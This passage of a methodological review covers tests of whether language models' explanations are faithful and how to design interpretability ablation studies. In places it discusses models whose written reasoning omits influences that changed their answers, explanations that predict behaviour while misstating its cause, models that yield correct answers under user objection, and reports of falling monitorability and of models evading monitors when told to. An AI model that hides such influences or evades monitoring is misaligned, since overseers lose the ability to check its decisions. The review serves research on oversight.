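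Their strongest evidence comes from swapping the reasoning between conditions. They gave each model the question without the hint, together with reasoning that the model had written when given the hint but that did not mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this raised the probability of the hinted answer in every model and task, so part of the hint's influence passed through the written reasoning. It is less clear what kind of reasoning had this effect. Some of the text may have stated the hinted answer outright, and models often copy a stated answer, as Garcia's experiments with answer lines showed. A one-sided argument for the hinted option would have the same effect.

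The objection succeeds against the claim that reasoning that omits the hint is decoration added after the fact. It is much less reassuring to someone monitoring a model for hidden influences, who still cannot learn from the text that a hint changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the mention rate usefully measures whether a model reports a known influence.

Zaman and Srivastava's own mention rates depend on an unreliable judge. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. If these figures come from the same sample, about 16% of the texts mentioned the hint, so a judge that always answered "no mention" would have agreed with the human labels 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava's conclusions did not change when they repeated the replacement test on reasoning that contained none of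 the hint's words.

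## Explanations scored by how well they predict behaviour

A hint test covers only the influences that researchers plant. A broader test is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do, a property that researchers call simulatability. The observer, who can be a person or another language model, sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts how the model will answer the related one. The observer does this once without the model's explanation and once with it, and the difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain. The observer's accuracy can reach a floor or a ceiling.

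### People predicting a game-playing agent

In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had 86 people watch a program play a game like noughts and crosses, with 36 squares and four in a row needed to win. Seven groups saw different combinations of charts showing how the program valued each square, and an eighth group saw none. Everyone predicted the program's next move four times. Ten people got the first prediction right, three got the second, three got the third and 80 got the fourth. With scores this close to the floor or ceiling, the researchers found no significant differences between the groups.

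They then gave partial credit according to how highly the program ranked the predicted square. On the first prediction, people who saw one pair of charts chose squares that were on average 15.4 places below the program's choice, compared with 10.6 for people who saw no charts. The groups now differed significantly (p = 0.042). This was the only significant result among several tests, so it is weak evidence that the charts misled people. But right-or-wrong scoring had little chance of detecting such a difference, because the eight groups gave only ten right answers in total.

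Some scores were at the ceiling even with partial credit. Scores for the second and third predictions rose from the floor to the ceiling because many people had chosen squares that the program ranked almost as highly as its actual move. Nearly everyone predicted the fourth move because it won the game, so no scoring rule could separate the groups on it.

### Tests that need the model to fail

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) argues that most faithfulness tests will stop working as models improve. These tests check whether a model's explanation mentions a misleading hint it followed or a reasoning error it made, so they can't score a model that does neither. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem and consider it inevitable.

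The argument is convincing for reasoning errors, which become rarer as models improve. It is less convincing for hints, because the more accurate models in Young's study were not clearly better at resisting them. Resistance to hints may depend more on training than on general ability.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

The alternative that Mayne and colleagues propose does not need the model to fail. They divide the simulatability gain by the largest gain possible:

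NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is 1 when the explanations make every prediction correct, 0 when they do not help, and negative when they make predictions worse.

The researchers turned seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave, or whom a self-driving car should hit. They paired each of 7,000 questions with a related one from the same data. On most datasets, the two differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and cholesterol level. They tested 18 models and averaged the accuracy of five predictor models. The table shows a selection.

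| Model explained | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 0.28 |

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and an NSG of 0.11 to 0.37. The smallest models scored lowest, but a model with only 4 billion parameters scored highest. Mayne and colleagues conclude that faithfulness improves with size only up to a modest level of capability.

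Dividing by the headroom made little difference in this study, because accuracy without explanations was between 64% and 75% for every model. The rank correlation between the raw gains and the NSG scores is 0.93. The division matters more when baselines differ more. A rise from 80% to 86% gives an NSG of 0.30, and a rise from 95% to 96% gives 0.20, although the first rise is six times as large.

The second score is also less certain because its denominator is small. On 1,000 pairs, it comes from ten additional correct predictions out of a possible 50. Five more or five fewer would change it to 0.30 or 0.10, but would change the first score only to 0.325 or 0.275. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and their baselines were low enough to avoid it.

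### Which floor and which ceiling

NSG uses the predictors' accuracy without the explanation as its floor, but a trivial method can sometimes do better. Qwen3-0.6B gave the same answer to almost every question in the data, so an observer who always predicted that it would repeat its previous answer should have been right most of the time, and probably more often than the predictors were with its explanations. When a model's answer had stayed the same, the predictors wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. Part of the gain therefore came from correcting a mistake that the simple rule of predicting no change would avoid.

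The choice of baseline, which sets the floor, can reverse a ranking. Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest score in its family in the main test, but the highest when Mayne and colleagues used a baseline in which the predictor saw only the new question. The model tends to repeat one answer, which is hard to guess in advance but obvious after one example, and this baseline credited the explanation condition with revealing that tendency.

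A useful null control is an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer. Mayne and colleagues used this control with the top three models in each of five families. Average NSG per family was 0.30 to 0.36 with a model's own explanations and 0.28 to 0.33 with another model's. A model's own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But about nine tenths of the gain did not require such knowledge, because another model's explanations also produced it. Those explanations may help because models use similar criteria, or because any reasonable argument for the original answer makes predictors less likely to expect a change.

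The ceiling of 1 is also too high for a model that answers inconsistently. Mayne and colleagues sampled many answers from two models and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always chose each model's most common answer. This predictor would reach an NSG of 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma-3-27B. The models' actual scores were nearly equal, at 0.36 and 0.35, but Qwen's explanations achieved 46% of the possible score and Gemma's 38%. Using 1 as the ceiling matters more when baseline predictions are already good. If inconsistency limits accuracy to 97% and the baseline is 95%, even perfect explanations cannot raise NSG above 0.40.

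The division also does not remove the influence of the predictor. Explanations raised accuracy by 11 to 12 points for the three weaker predictors, whose baselines were between 65% and 68%, and by about 5 points for the two stronger ones, whose baselines were 78% and 79%. These figures imply an NSG of about 0.33 to 0.36 for the weaker predictors and 0.23 to 0.24 for the stronger ones, although the stronger ones made far fewer predictions. A study that switched to better predictors could therefore report lower faithfulness even if the explanations had not changed.

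Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found the same pattern on yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. Explanations raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger judge's by about 15. Hong and Roth attribute the difference to the stronger judge having less room to improve, but it scored only 62.7% without explanations even on the questions where it did best. Some of the weaker judge's gain may reflect a greater willingness to guess, because the judges could decline to answer and its score without explanations on the same questions was 40.5%, which is below chance.

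### When training makes behaviour predictable

NSG can also fall because a model's behaviour becomes easier to predict. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to make its stated rules agree with its behaviour. One version trained the model to describe more accurately when it refuses requests, and another trained it to follow the rules it stated. Gemini 2.5 Flash then predicted whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the relevant rule. The accuracies with the rule can be calculated from the other two columns.

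| Training | Accuracy without rule | Accuracy with rule | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 70.6% | −0.09 |
| Of explanations | 73.2% | 94.9% | 0.81 |
| Of behaviour | 78.5% | 72.3% | −0.29 |

Behaviour training lowered NSG by 0.20 because accuracy without the rule rose. Predictions with the rule also became slightly more accurate. If accuracy without the rule had stayed at 73.0%, the score would have been −0.03. Pres and colleagues explain that the original rules were vague, so training the model to follow them made it behave like a typical well-aligned model, which Gemini could predict without seeing the rules. They add that the model may also have failed to follow its rules on new requests.

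A second test in the same study gave a different impression. Gemini wrote new requests that the model should refuse according to its own rule, and the researchers counted how often it refused. Behaviour training raised this share from 36% to 62%, and explanation training raised it to 92%. The test has no baseline to subtract, so more predictable behaviour cannot lower the score. But a model that said it would refuse everything, and then did, would also get a perfect score.

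The models almost always complied with requests that their rules allowed, so that half of the test had no room to show an improvement, and only the refusals could show a difference between the versions. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly everything from the start, so during training a vague rule fitted its behaviour as well as a precise one, and the training had little effect on how well its rules predicted refusals.

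### Observers who solve the task themselves

A capable observer may ignore the explanation and answer the question directly. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked four language models to predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that identifies a person's profession from a biography. They chose test items so that the classifier was right on half of them. An observer who always gave the true answer would therefore score 50%.

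On several datasets, predictors that saw only the task description and class names scored above 70%. They must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about it, presumably because they found the same texts confusing. Adding explanations changed few predictions. On film reviews, the predictors gave the true answer almost every time under every condition, so their agreement with the classifier stayed near 50%. The clearest gains came on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the baseline was lower.

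Telling the predictor to imitate the model may not help. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* instructs the predictor not to answer the question itself. But when Poché and colleagues added an explicit instruction to simulate the classifier, scores generally fell. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may follow such instructions better.

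Replacing the class names with labels like "Class 1" prevents predictors from using what they already know, but it rewards explanations that reveal what the labels stand for. Poché and colleagues tested this with an explanation that only linked each label to its original name. It contained no information about how the classifier worked, but it scored higher than every real concept-based explanation. Explanations of the test item carry a similar risk, because they can state the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore shows its predictors only which parts of the input mattered.

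Mayne and colleagues partly avoid these problems. Their predictors see an explanation of a different question, and many of their questions have no answer that the predictor could work out with confidence. On a mathematics test that both the predictor and the explained model can solve, the predictor would need no explanation, so NSG would have almost no headroom. NSG therefore stays informative only if researchers keep finding questions on which the model's choices are hard to guess.

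### Prediction and cause

An explanation can predict behaviour without describing what caused it. Suppose a model decides loan applications by postcode, but its stated explanation is income. If richer and poorer applicants live in different districts, the false explanation will often lead to the right prediction. Testing pairs of applicants who differ in income but share a postcode would show that the explanation is false, but the average score can stay high if such pairs are rare.

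Mayne and colleagues' test randomly ordered the explanations and answers, which probably put about half of the explanations after the answer, where they could not have caused it. In the Qwen3 family, explanations written for the user also predicted behaviour better than the chain of thought did, but the chains of thought were more than five times as long, and the predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant parts. Presentation also matters in other ways. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that putting influential sentences into a fixed template helped a predictor, while fluent wording did not always help.

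A faithful explanation can also score zero. If a model refuses a request because the request is dangerous, and the observer has already assumed this, a truthful explanation of the refusal doesn't improve the observer's prediction. Testing whether the danger caused the refusal requires an intervention, such as changing a reasoning step or an internal activation.

Averages can also hide serious failures. Gemma-3-12B had an NSG of 0.34 overall but −0.30 on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it swerved. In their published breakdown of ten models, 6% to 15% of each model's explanations were followed by wrong predictions from all five predictors. They call these explanations highly misleading, but the count can include cases where the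 predictors would have been wrong anyway.

### What developers report

In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on safety tests published with the model, Anthropic wrote that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues quote this statement and connect the lack of evaluations with the vanishing signal.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, reports a related measure, monitorability, or how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning. This measure was not stuck at a ceiling, and the card describes a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A fall in monitorability need not mean a fall in faithfulness, since reasoning can be accurate but too brief to help a monitor. OpenAI also says its evidence that such models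 could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which it told them to. Such tests do not depend on models making mistakes on their own, but they measure what a model can hide on request rather than whether its ordinary reasoning reflects how it reached an answer.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the card's account of the limits of its alignment tests. The change log now includes the warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

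## Designing a study that compares weak and strong models

Suppose researchers want to know whether removing a component matters equally in three models that score 30%, 65% and 97% on a test with four options per question. Even if it does, the models will lose different amounts of accuracy. Under the logistic formula with guessing, a removal that reduces t (ability minus difficulty) by 1 in every model lowers accuracy by 3.1 percentage points in the weak model, 17.8 in the middle one and 4.6 in the strong one. The study must be designed so that researchers can recognise these losses as the same effect, or can tell when they are unable to.

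The three models do not share components, so the researchers also need a rule for choosing comparable ones. In each model, they might take the 3% of attention heads that contribute most to copying earlier words, measured on a separate copying task that all three models do well. Choosing heads by their effect on the test itself would put the weak model at a disadvantage, because its measured effects are mostly noise. The rule would pick almost random heads, and removing them would do little.

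### The pilot

A pilot can rule out models that lack the behaviour or have already mastered the task. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, needed a model to screen problems for difficulty, so it gave each candidate two attempts at each of 30 problems. Llama-3.2-3B solved 0 of 60 and Nemotron-3-Nano solved 58 of 60, so the researchers dropped both. Llama put its answer in the required format in only 28 of its 60 attempts, so its score of zero is partly due to formatting, which a better prompt might fix.

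Sixty questions are enough to identify extreme accuracies, but not to reliably distinguish 30% accuracy from the 25% expected from guessing. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 600 questions. A weak model with 30% accuracy would probably pass a test for above-chance performance, but only narrowly, because it knows about 7% of the answers and nearly four in five of its correct answers are lucky guesses.

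The pilot should also estimate how often each model gets each question right. When a model answers immediately, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the probability it gives to the right letter. In his example, where difficulty is spread evenly, this removes two thirds of the variance of the average score. When the model reasons in writing first, researchers have to sample several answers per question instead, and two answers remove a third of the variance while four remove half. Miller advises against reducing the noise by making the model always choose its most probable answer. On a true-or-false test, a question where the model gives the right answer a probability of 55% would then get full marks and one at 45% would get zero, which triples the variance between questions in his example.

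### Common or matched questions

If all three models answer the same questions, differences between their results can't be due to differences in the questions. But many of those questions will be too hard for the weak model and too easy for the strong one. Choosing questions of intermediate difficulty for each model makes the comparison more sensitive, but it means testing the weak model on easy questions and the strong one on hard questions.

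Selecting problems that a model solves only some of the time takes many runs. Bogdan and colleagues ran their model ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems to find ten that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. Within each solution, they analysed only the sentences before the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, because later sentences could hardly change it. This method suits a study of one model, but in a comparison each model would need its own search and would end up with its own set of problems.

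The same range would work badly on a four-option test. A model that guesses at random gets between three and seven of ten attempts right 47% of the time, so nearly half of the questions it knows nothing about would pass. A range of 44% to 81% corresponds to knowing the answer 25% to 75% of the time and guessing otherwise. With ten attempts, about 8% of questions answered by pure guessing would still pass, so more attempts are advisable.

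Problem sets matched by the same rule can differ greatly in size between models. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* started with 500 mathematics problems and kept, for each model, the ones that model failed four times. This left 345 problems for Llama-3.2-1B, 36 for Qwen3-8B and 5 for gpt-oss-20b.

A reasonable compromise is to use a common set of 2,000 questions for the main analysis and matched subsets for a secondary one. Researchers should use the pilot data to choose the subsets and then measure the effect on fresh answers, as in the split-sample hint tests.

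### Controls in each model

The null control removes random heads. Huang drew each replacement from the same layer as the head it replaced, and excluded the heads under study. This was sensible because four of his five heads were in the first two layers, where any removal might do unusual damage. The layer-matched heads had a somewhat larger average effect than heads drawn from anywhere in the model (0.051 against 0.029). With B random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 draws cannot give a p-value below 0.048, while 99 can reach 0.01. Shuffled changes of the same size, like those in the MambaVision study, would also control for the size of the disturbance.

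Each model needs its own null control. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) removed heads that seemed to help two Pythia models tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. In the 14-million-parameter model, the effect of removing these heads in one layer persisted throughout training. In the 410-million-parameter model, removing them had no more effect than removing baseline heads by the end of training.

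The positive control shows how large an effect can get, and that maximum also varies between models. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removed internal features from five models on LogiQA and estimated an upper bound for the effect. The bound was 0.156 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.678 for Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-8B, the null controls had average effects of 0.141 to 0.172. An effect of 0.15 would therefore be close to the maximum in Llama-3.1-8B but indistinguishable from the null controls in Qwen3-8B.

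A positive control can also be too easy. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction in the activations of eight models that predicts whether a model will abandon a right answer when the user objects. As a positive control, they used the same method to detect whether the user had objected at all, and it scored a perfect 1.000 in every model. They conclude that where they found no usable direction, none was there. But a control at its ceiling shows only that the method detects very strong signals. The method might still miss a moderate one in their smallest model, which had just 17 usable questions and which they call underpowered. A graded control would be more informative. The researchers could weaken a component known to matter by 25%, 50% and 100%, and check which of these changes the test detects in each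 model.

### Outcome and scale

Researchers should report a continuous outcome alongside accuracy, such as the log-odds of the right option against the other three, averaged over different orders of the options. The log-odds can fall in both the weak and the strong model even if no answer changes. They are not necessarily comparable between models, because some models' raw scores are more spread out than others'. Dividing each model's effect by the effect of its positive control helps, provided researchers also publish the undivided numbers.

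Researchers should choose the main scale before seeing results, as Garg recommends for the floor of a probe. For this study, it could be the fall in t for accuracy and the fall in log-odds for the continuous outcome, and they would claim unequal effects only if both gave the same ordering. Otherwise, they may have many defensible analyses to choose from. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) planned 18,480 for circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small, and concluded that the evidence did not hold up under this variation. Its researchers registered their plan in advance and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

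The plan should also specify numerical precision, because about one in ten of Aamir and Bin Adil's labels changed when they switched from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic.

### Power and minimum headroom

For each model, the smallest loss of accuracy that the study has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the model's accuracy and n the number of questions. The factor 2.8 corresponds to a false positive rate of 5%. The table uses 2,000 equally difficult questions and treats the answers before and after the removal as independent.

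| | Weak | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 65% | 97% |
| Largest loss before reaching chance | 5 points | 40 points | 72 points |
| Loss if t falls by 1 | 3.1 points | 17.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Smallest detectable loss | 4.1 points | 4.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Standard error of the fall in t | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

The study would easily detect a fall of 1 in t in the middle and strong models, but would probably miss it in the weak one. Detecting that t falls further in one model than in another is harder still. The smallest detectable difference is about 0.5 between the middle and strong models, and about 1.6 between the weak and middle ones, which is larger than the fall of 1. Measuring the fall as precisely in the weak model as in the strong one would take about 26,000 questions.

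A study can set a minimum headroom rule in advance. For example, it could treat a model's result as uninformative unless the positive control lowers the model's accuracy by at least twice the smallest detectable loss. To pass, a model needs an accuracy of at least 33% with 2,000 questions, or about 43% with 500. The weak model fails even with 2,000 questions, because it can lose only 5 points and the rule requires 8. The strong model is well above chance but could also fail, since surplus confidence or backup components could keep its accuracy from falling. The factor of two is a judgement, and a stricter study could use three.

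Pairing the answers to each question before and after the removal improves these figures if the answers correlate. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the weak model's smallest detectable loss to 2.9 points, which is still more than half of its headroom. The weak model's log-odds might meet the same rule, and the study could then draw conclusions about log-odds but not about accuracy.

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports the smallest detectable effect for each model. One model's score differed by 27.6 points between two wordings, but its smallest detectable effect was 34.9 points, so the study could neither establish nor rule out an effect of that size. The paper also notes that comparing an effect with this threshold after testing it only restates the p-value.

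The ablations by Aamir and Bin Adil show why a difference between models needs its own test. Removing their direction lowered the rate of switching from a right answer to a wrong one by 4.8 points in Qwen2.5-7B (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3) and by 2.1 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B (interval from a fall of 5.9 to a rise of 2.1). They describe the result for the smaller model as no effect, but its interval includes the 4.8-point fall they found in the larger one. The two effects differ by 2.7 points, with a standard error of about 2.7, so there is little evidence that the direction matters more in the larger model. Their result for Llama-3.1-8B is more informative because its interval excludes a fall of more than 2.0 points.

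Their strongest model, Qwen2.5-14B, switched to a wrong answer in only 15.1% of the conversations, which left 123 examples to learn from. The direction predicted these switches less well than in the 7-billion-parameter model (0.72 against 0.78), and Aamir and Bin Adil cannot tell whether the direction is weaker or the examples were too few.

### The analysis

A hierarchical logistic model can analyse all the answers together:

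P(right) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−(aₘ − bᵢ − dₘr))).

Here aₘ is the ability of model m, bᵢ is the difficulty of question i, and r is 1 if the researchers removed the component and 0 if they did not. Removing the component lowers t by dₘ, so the study tests whether dₘ is the same for all three models. Shuffling the options makes 0.25 a reasonable floor even for a model that prefers one letter. The full version should also let difficulty vary between models and the effect of the removal vary between questions.

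"Hierarchical" means that the questions' difficulties come from a common distribution, so the estimate for a question with few answers also uses data from the other questions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses this partial pooling for repeated answers to the same items. Pooling the three values of dₘ in the same way would be risky. If the true values had a standard deviation of 0.3 between models, the weak model's own data would have only about one fifth of the weight in its pooled estimate. The estimate would move towards the other two, making the effects look equal because the weak model's data contained so little information.

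A claim that the effects *are* equal needs an equivalence margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method that fixes such margins in advance and includes a null test comparing two samples from the same model. With a margin of 0.5 in t, the middle and strong models would pass an equivalence test about 72% of the time if their effects were equal. The weak model could not pass against either, because the 90% interval would extend more than 0.9 in both directions.

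Questions that share a passage or are translations of each other are not independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. The analysis should therefore treat each such group as a unit.

The paper should then give each model's accuracy before and after the removal, the number of questions, the control effects used as denominators, and the number of exclusions in each condition. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) handles exclusions well by dropping unreadable reports and their paired runs from its main analysis, then counting them as failures to report anything in a second analysis. Exclusion rates can differ between outcome measures, as they did in *Explanation Multiplicity*, so two measures may be based on different data.

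A study should also count faulty outputs. Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetition loops in 13% of its replies in the software that Aamir and Bin Adil used for ablations, compared with less than 1% in ordinary use. The loops were equally common with and without the ablation, so they did not favour either condition, but the model was not behaving normally in either.

### Looking at the results early

Null controls account for most of the runs. Suppose each question appears with four orders of the options. Running the intact model, the removal and the positive control on 2,000 questions takes 24,000 runs per model, and running 99 null controls on just 500 questions takes another 198,000. Researchers will want to stop once the answer is clear, but an ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance. If there is no effect and they check 20 times at equal intervals, stopping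 at the first significant result, they will wrongly find one about 25% of the time.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces such intervals with confidence sequences, which contain the true average at every sample size simultaneously with a probability of at least 95%. The simplest version divides the 5% error probability over all possible sample sizes, giving size n a share of

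δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²).

These shares add up to 5%. For scores between 0 and 1, the interval extends √(log(2/δₙ)/(2n)) on each side of the average. After 2,000 samples this is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval of the same type that is valid for only one check. The difference between two right-or-wrong scores can range from −1 to 1, which doubles the distance on each side to 14 points. That is far too wide to detect a drop in a model whose score can fall by at most 5 points.

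A second version of the interval is based on betting. For each candidate average m, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. Each score Y multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(Y − m), where λ is the bet, chosen using only earlier scores. If m is the true average, the bets are fair and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval keeps the candidates whose gamblers have fewer than 20 units.

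The betting intervals are much narrower when scores vary little. On the name task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee needed 102 samples to establish that a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the original behaviour on average, compared with 1,875 for the simpler version. In the three-model study, the betting intervals would save the most samples for the strong model, whose answers rarely change, and fewer for the weak one, whose guesses may change often.

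A valid confidence interval can still contain a misleading score. Asiaee clips each recovery to between 0 and 1, so in the earlier example of clipped noise, a confidence sequence would converge on 0.25 even though the component has no effect. He states that the method does not guarantee that a metric captures the intended mechanism. The result also depends on the intervention. One compressed image classifier matched the original 98.4% of the time when he swapped 10% of its internal units between inputs, but 55.9% of the time when he swapped half.

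### Screening questions by effect and noise

Another way to save runs is to drop questions that could not show an effect. Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2026), in *TraceBench*, do this for a different kind of test, in which AI agents study simulated measurements, such as the path of a bouncing ball, and work out which physical parameter changed. For each candidate problem, they simulate the path with and without the change and calculate

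effect-to-noise ratio = typical difference between the paths / expected measurement noise.

They keep the problem only if the ratio exceeds 2 in at least one measured quantity at the higher of two noise levels. The path must also differ by that much from a path where the parameter had its new value from the start, because otherwise nobody could tell that the parameter had changed.

For the three-model study, the numerator could be the fall in log-odds that the positive control causes on a question, and the denominator could be the standard deviation of the log-odds across harmless rewordings. Using the component under study instead of the positive control would select questions on which that component's effect happened to look large. Bendinelli and colleagues calculate their effects from noise-free simulations, but a language model's effects are estimates, so the screen should use different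 rewordings from the final test. Also comparing the positive control's effect with the effect of removing random heads would exclude questions on which any disturbance changes the log-odds.

Screening the questions does not guarantee headroom for every model. On the screened problems with little noise, GPT-5.5 scored 93.3% and MiniMax-M2.7 scored 29.3%, where chance was 18.9%. Screening also removes the advantage of a common question set if far more questions pass for one model than for another.

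### Harder questions and equal performance

Harder questions lower the strong model's score, but they may also change how it finds the answer. It might recall the answer to an easy question but work out the answer to a hard one in several steps. Removing a component that retrieves facts would then affect the two sets differently for reasons unrelated to the ceiling. Researchers can reduce this risk by varying difficulty within a single type of problem, for example by adding lookups, and checking in the middle model whether the same attention heads matter at each level. If they don't, the matched sets measure different mechanisms.

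Researchers could instead use training checkpoints to match the models' accuracy, as proposed in the discussion of the 2023 agreement-rate study. They would compare the finished middle model with a checkpoint of the strong model that scored 65%. This would test whether two models with the same accuracy depend equally on the component, but it would not answer the original question about finished models.

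A checkpoint from partway through training is a poor substitute for a weaker model that has finished training. *EvoLM* (2025) trained language models on 20 and 40 billion tokens and compared them with checkpoints taken at the same token counts during a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints did consistently worse, probably because the learning rate (the size of the training steps) had not finished its planned decrease.

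Models with equal accuracy can also differ internally. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) trained pairs of networks on the same material in different orders, then gave both the same further training. Their final accuracies averaged 98.6% and 98.5%, but their internal representations still differed. The paired networks disagreed on 2.74% of predictions, close to the 2.9% maximum possible at those accuracies, so they made almost none of the same errors.

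Some differences between equally accurate checkpoints come from the measure. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) followed one model over the second half of its training, when accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. The number of attention heads needed to reach an interchange accuracy of 95% went from two to three and back to two because the best pair's score, which stayed between 93.7% and 96.3%, crossed that threshold twice.
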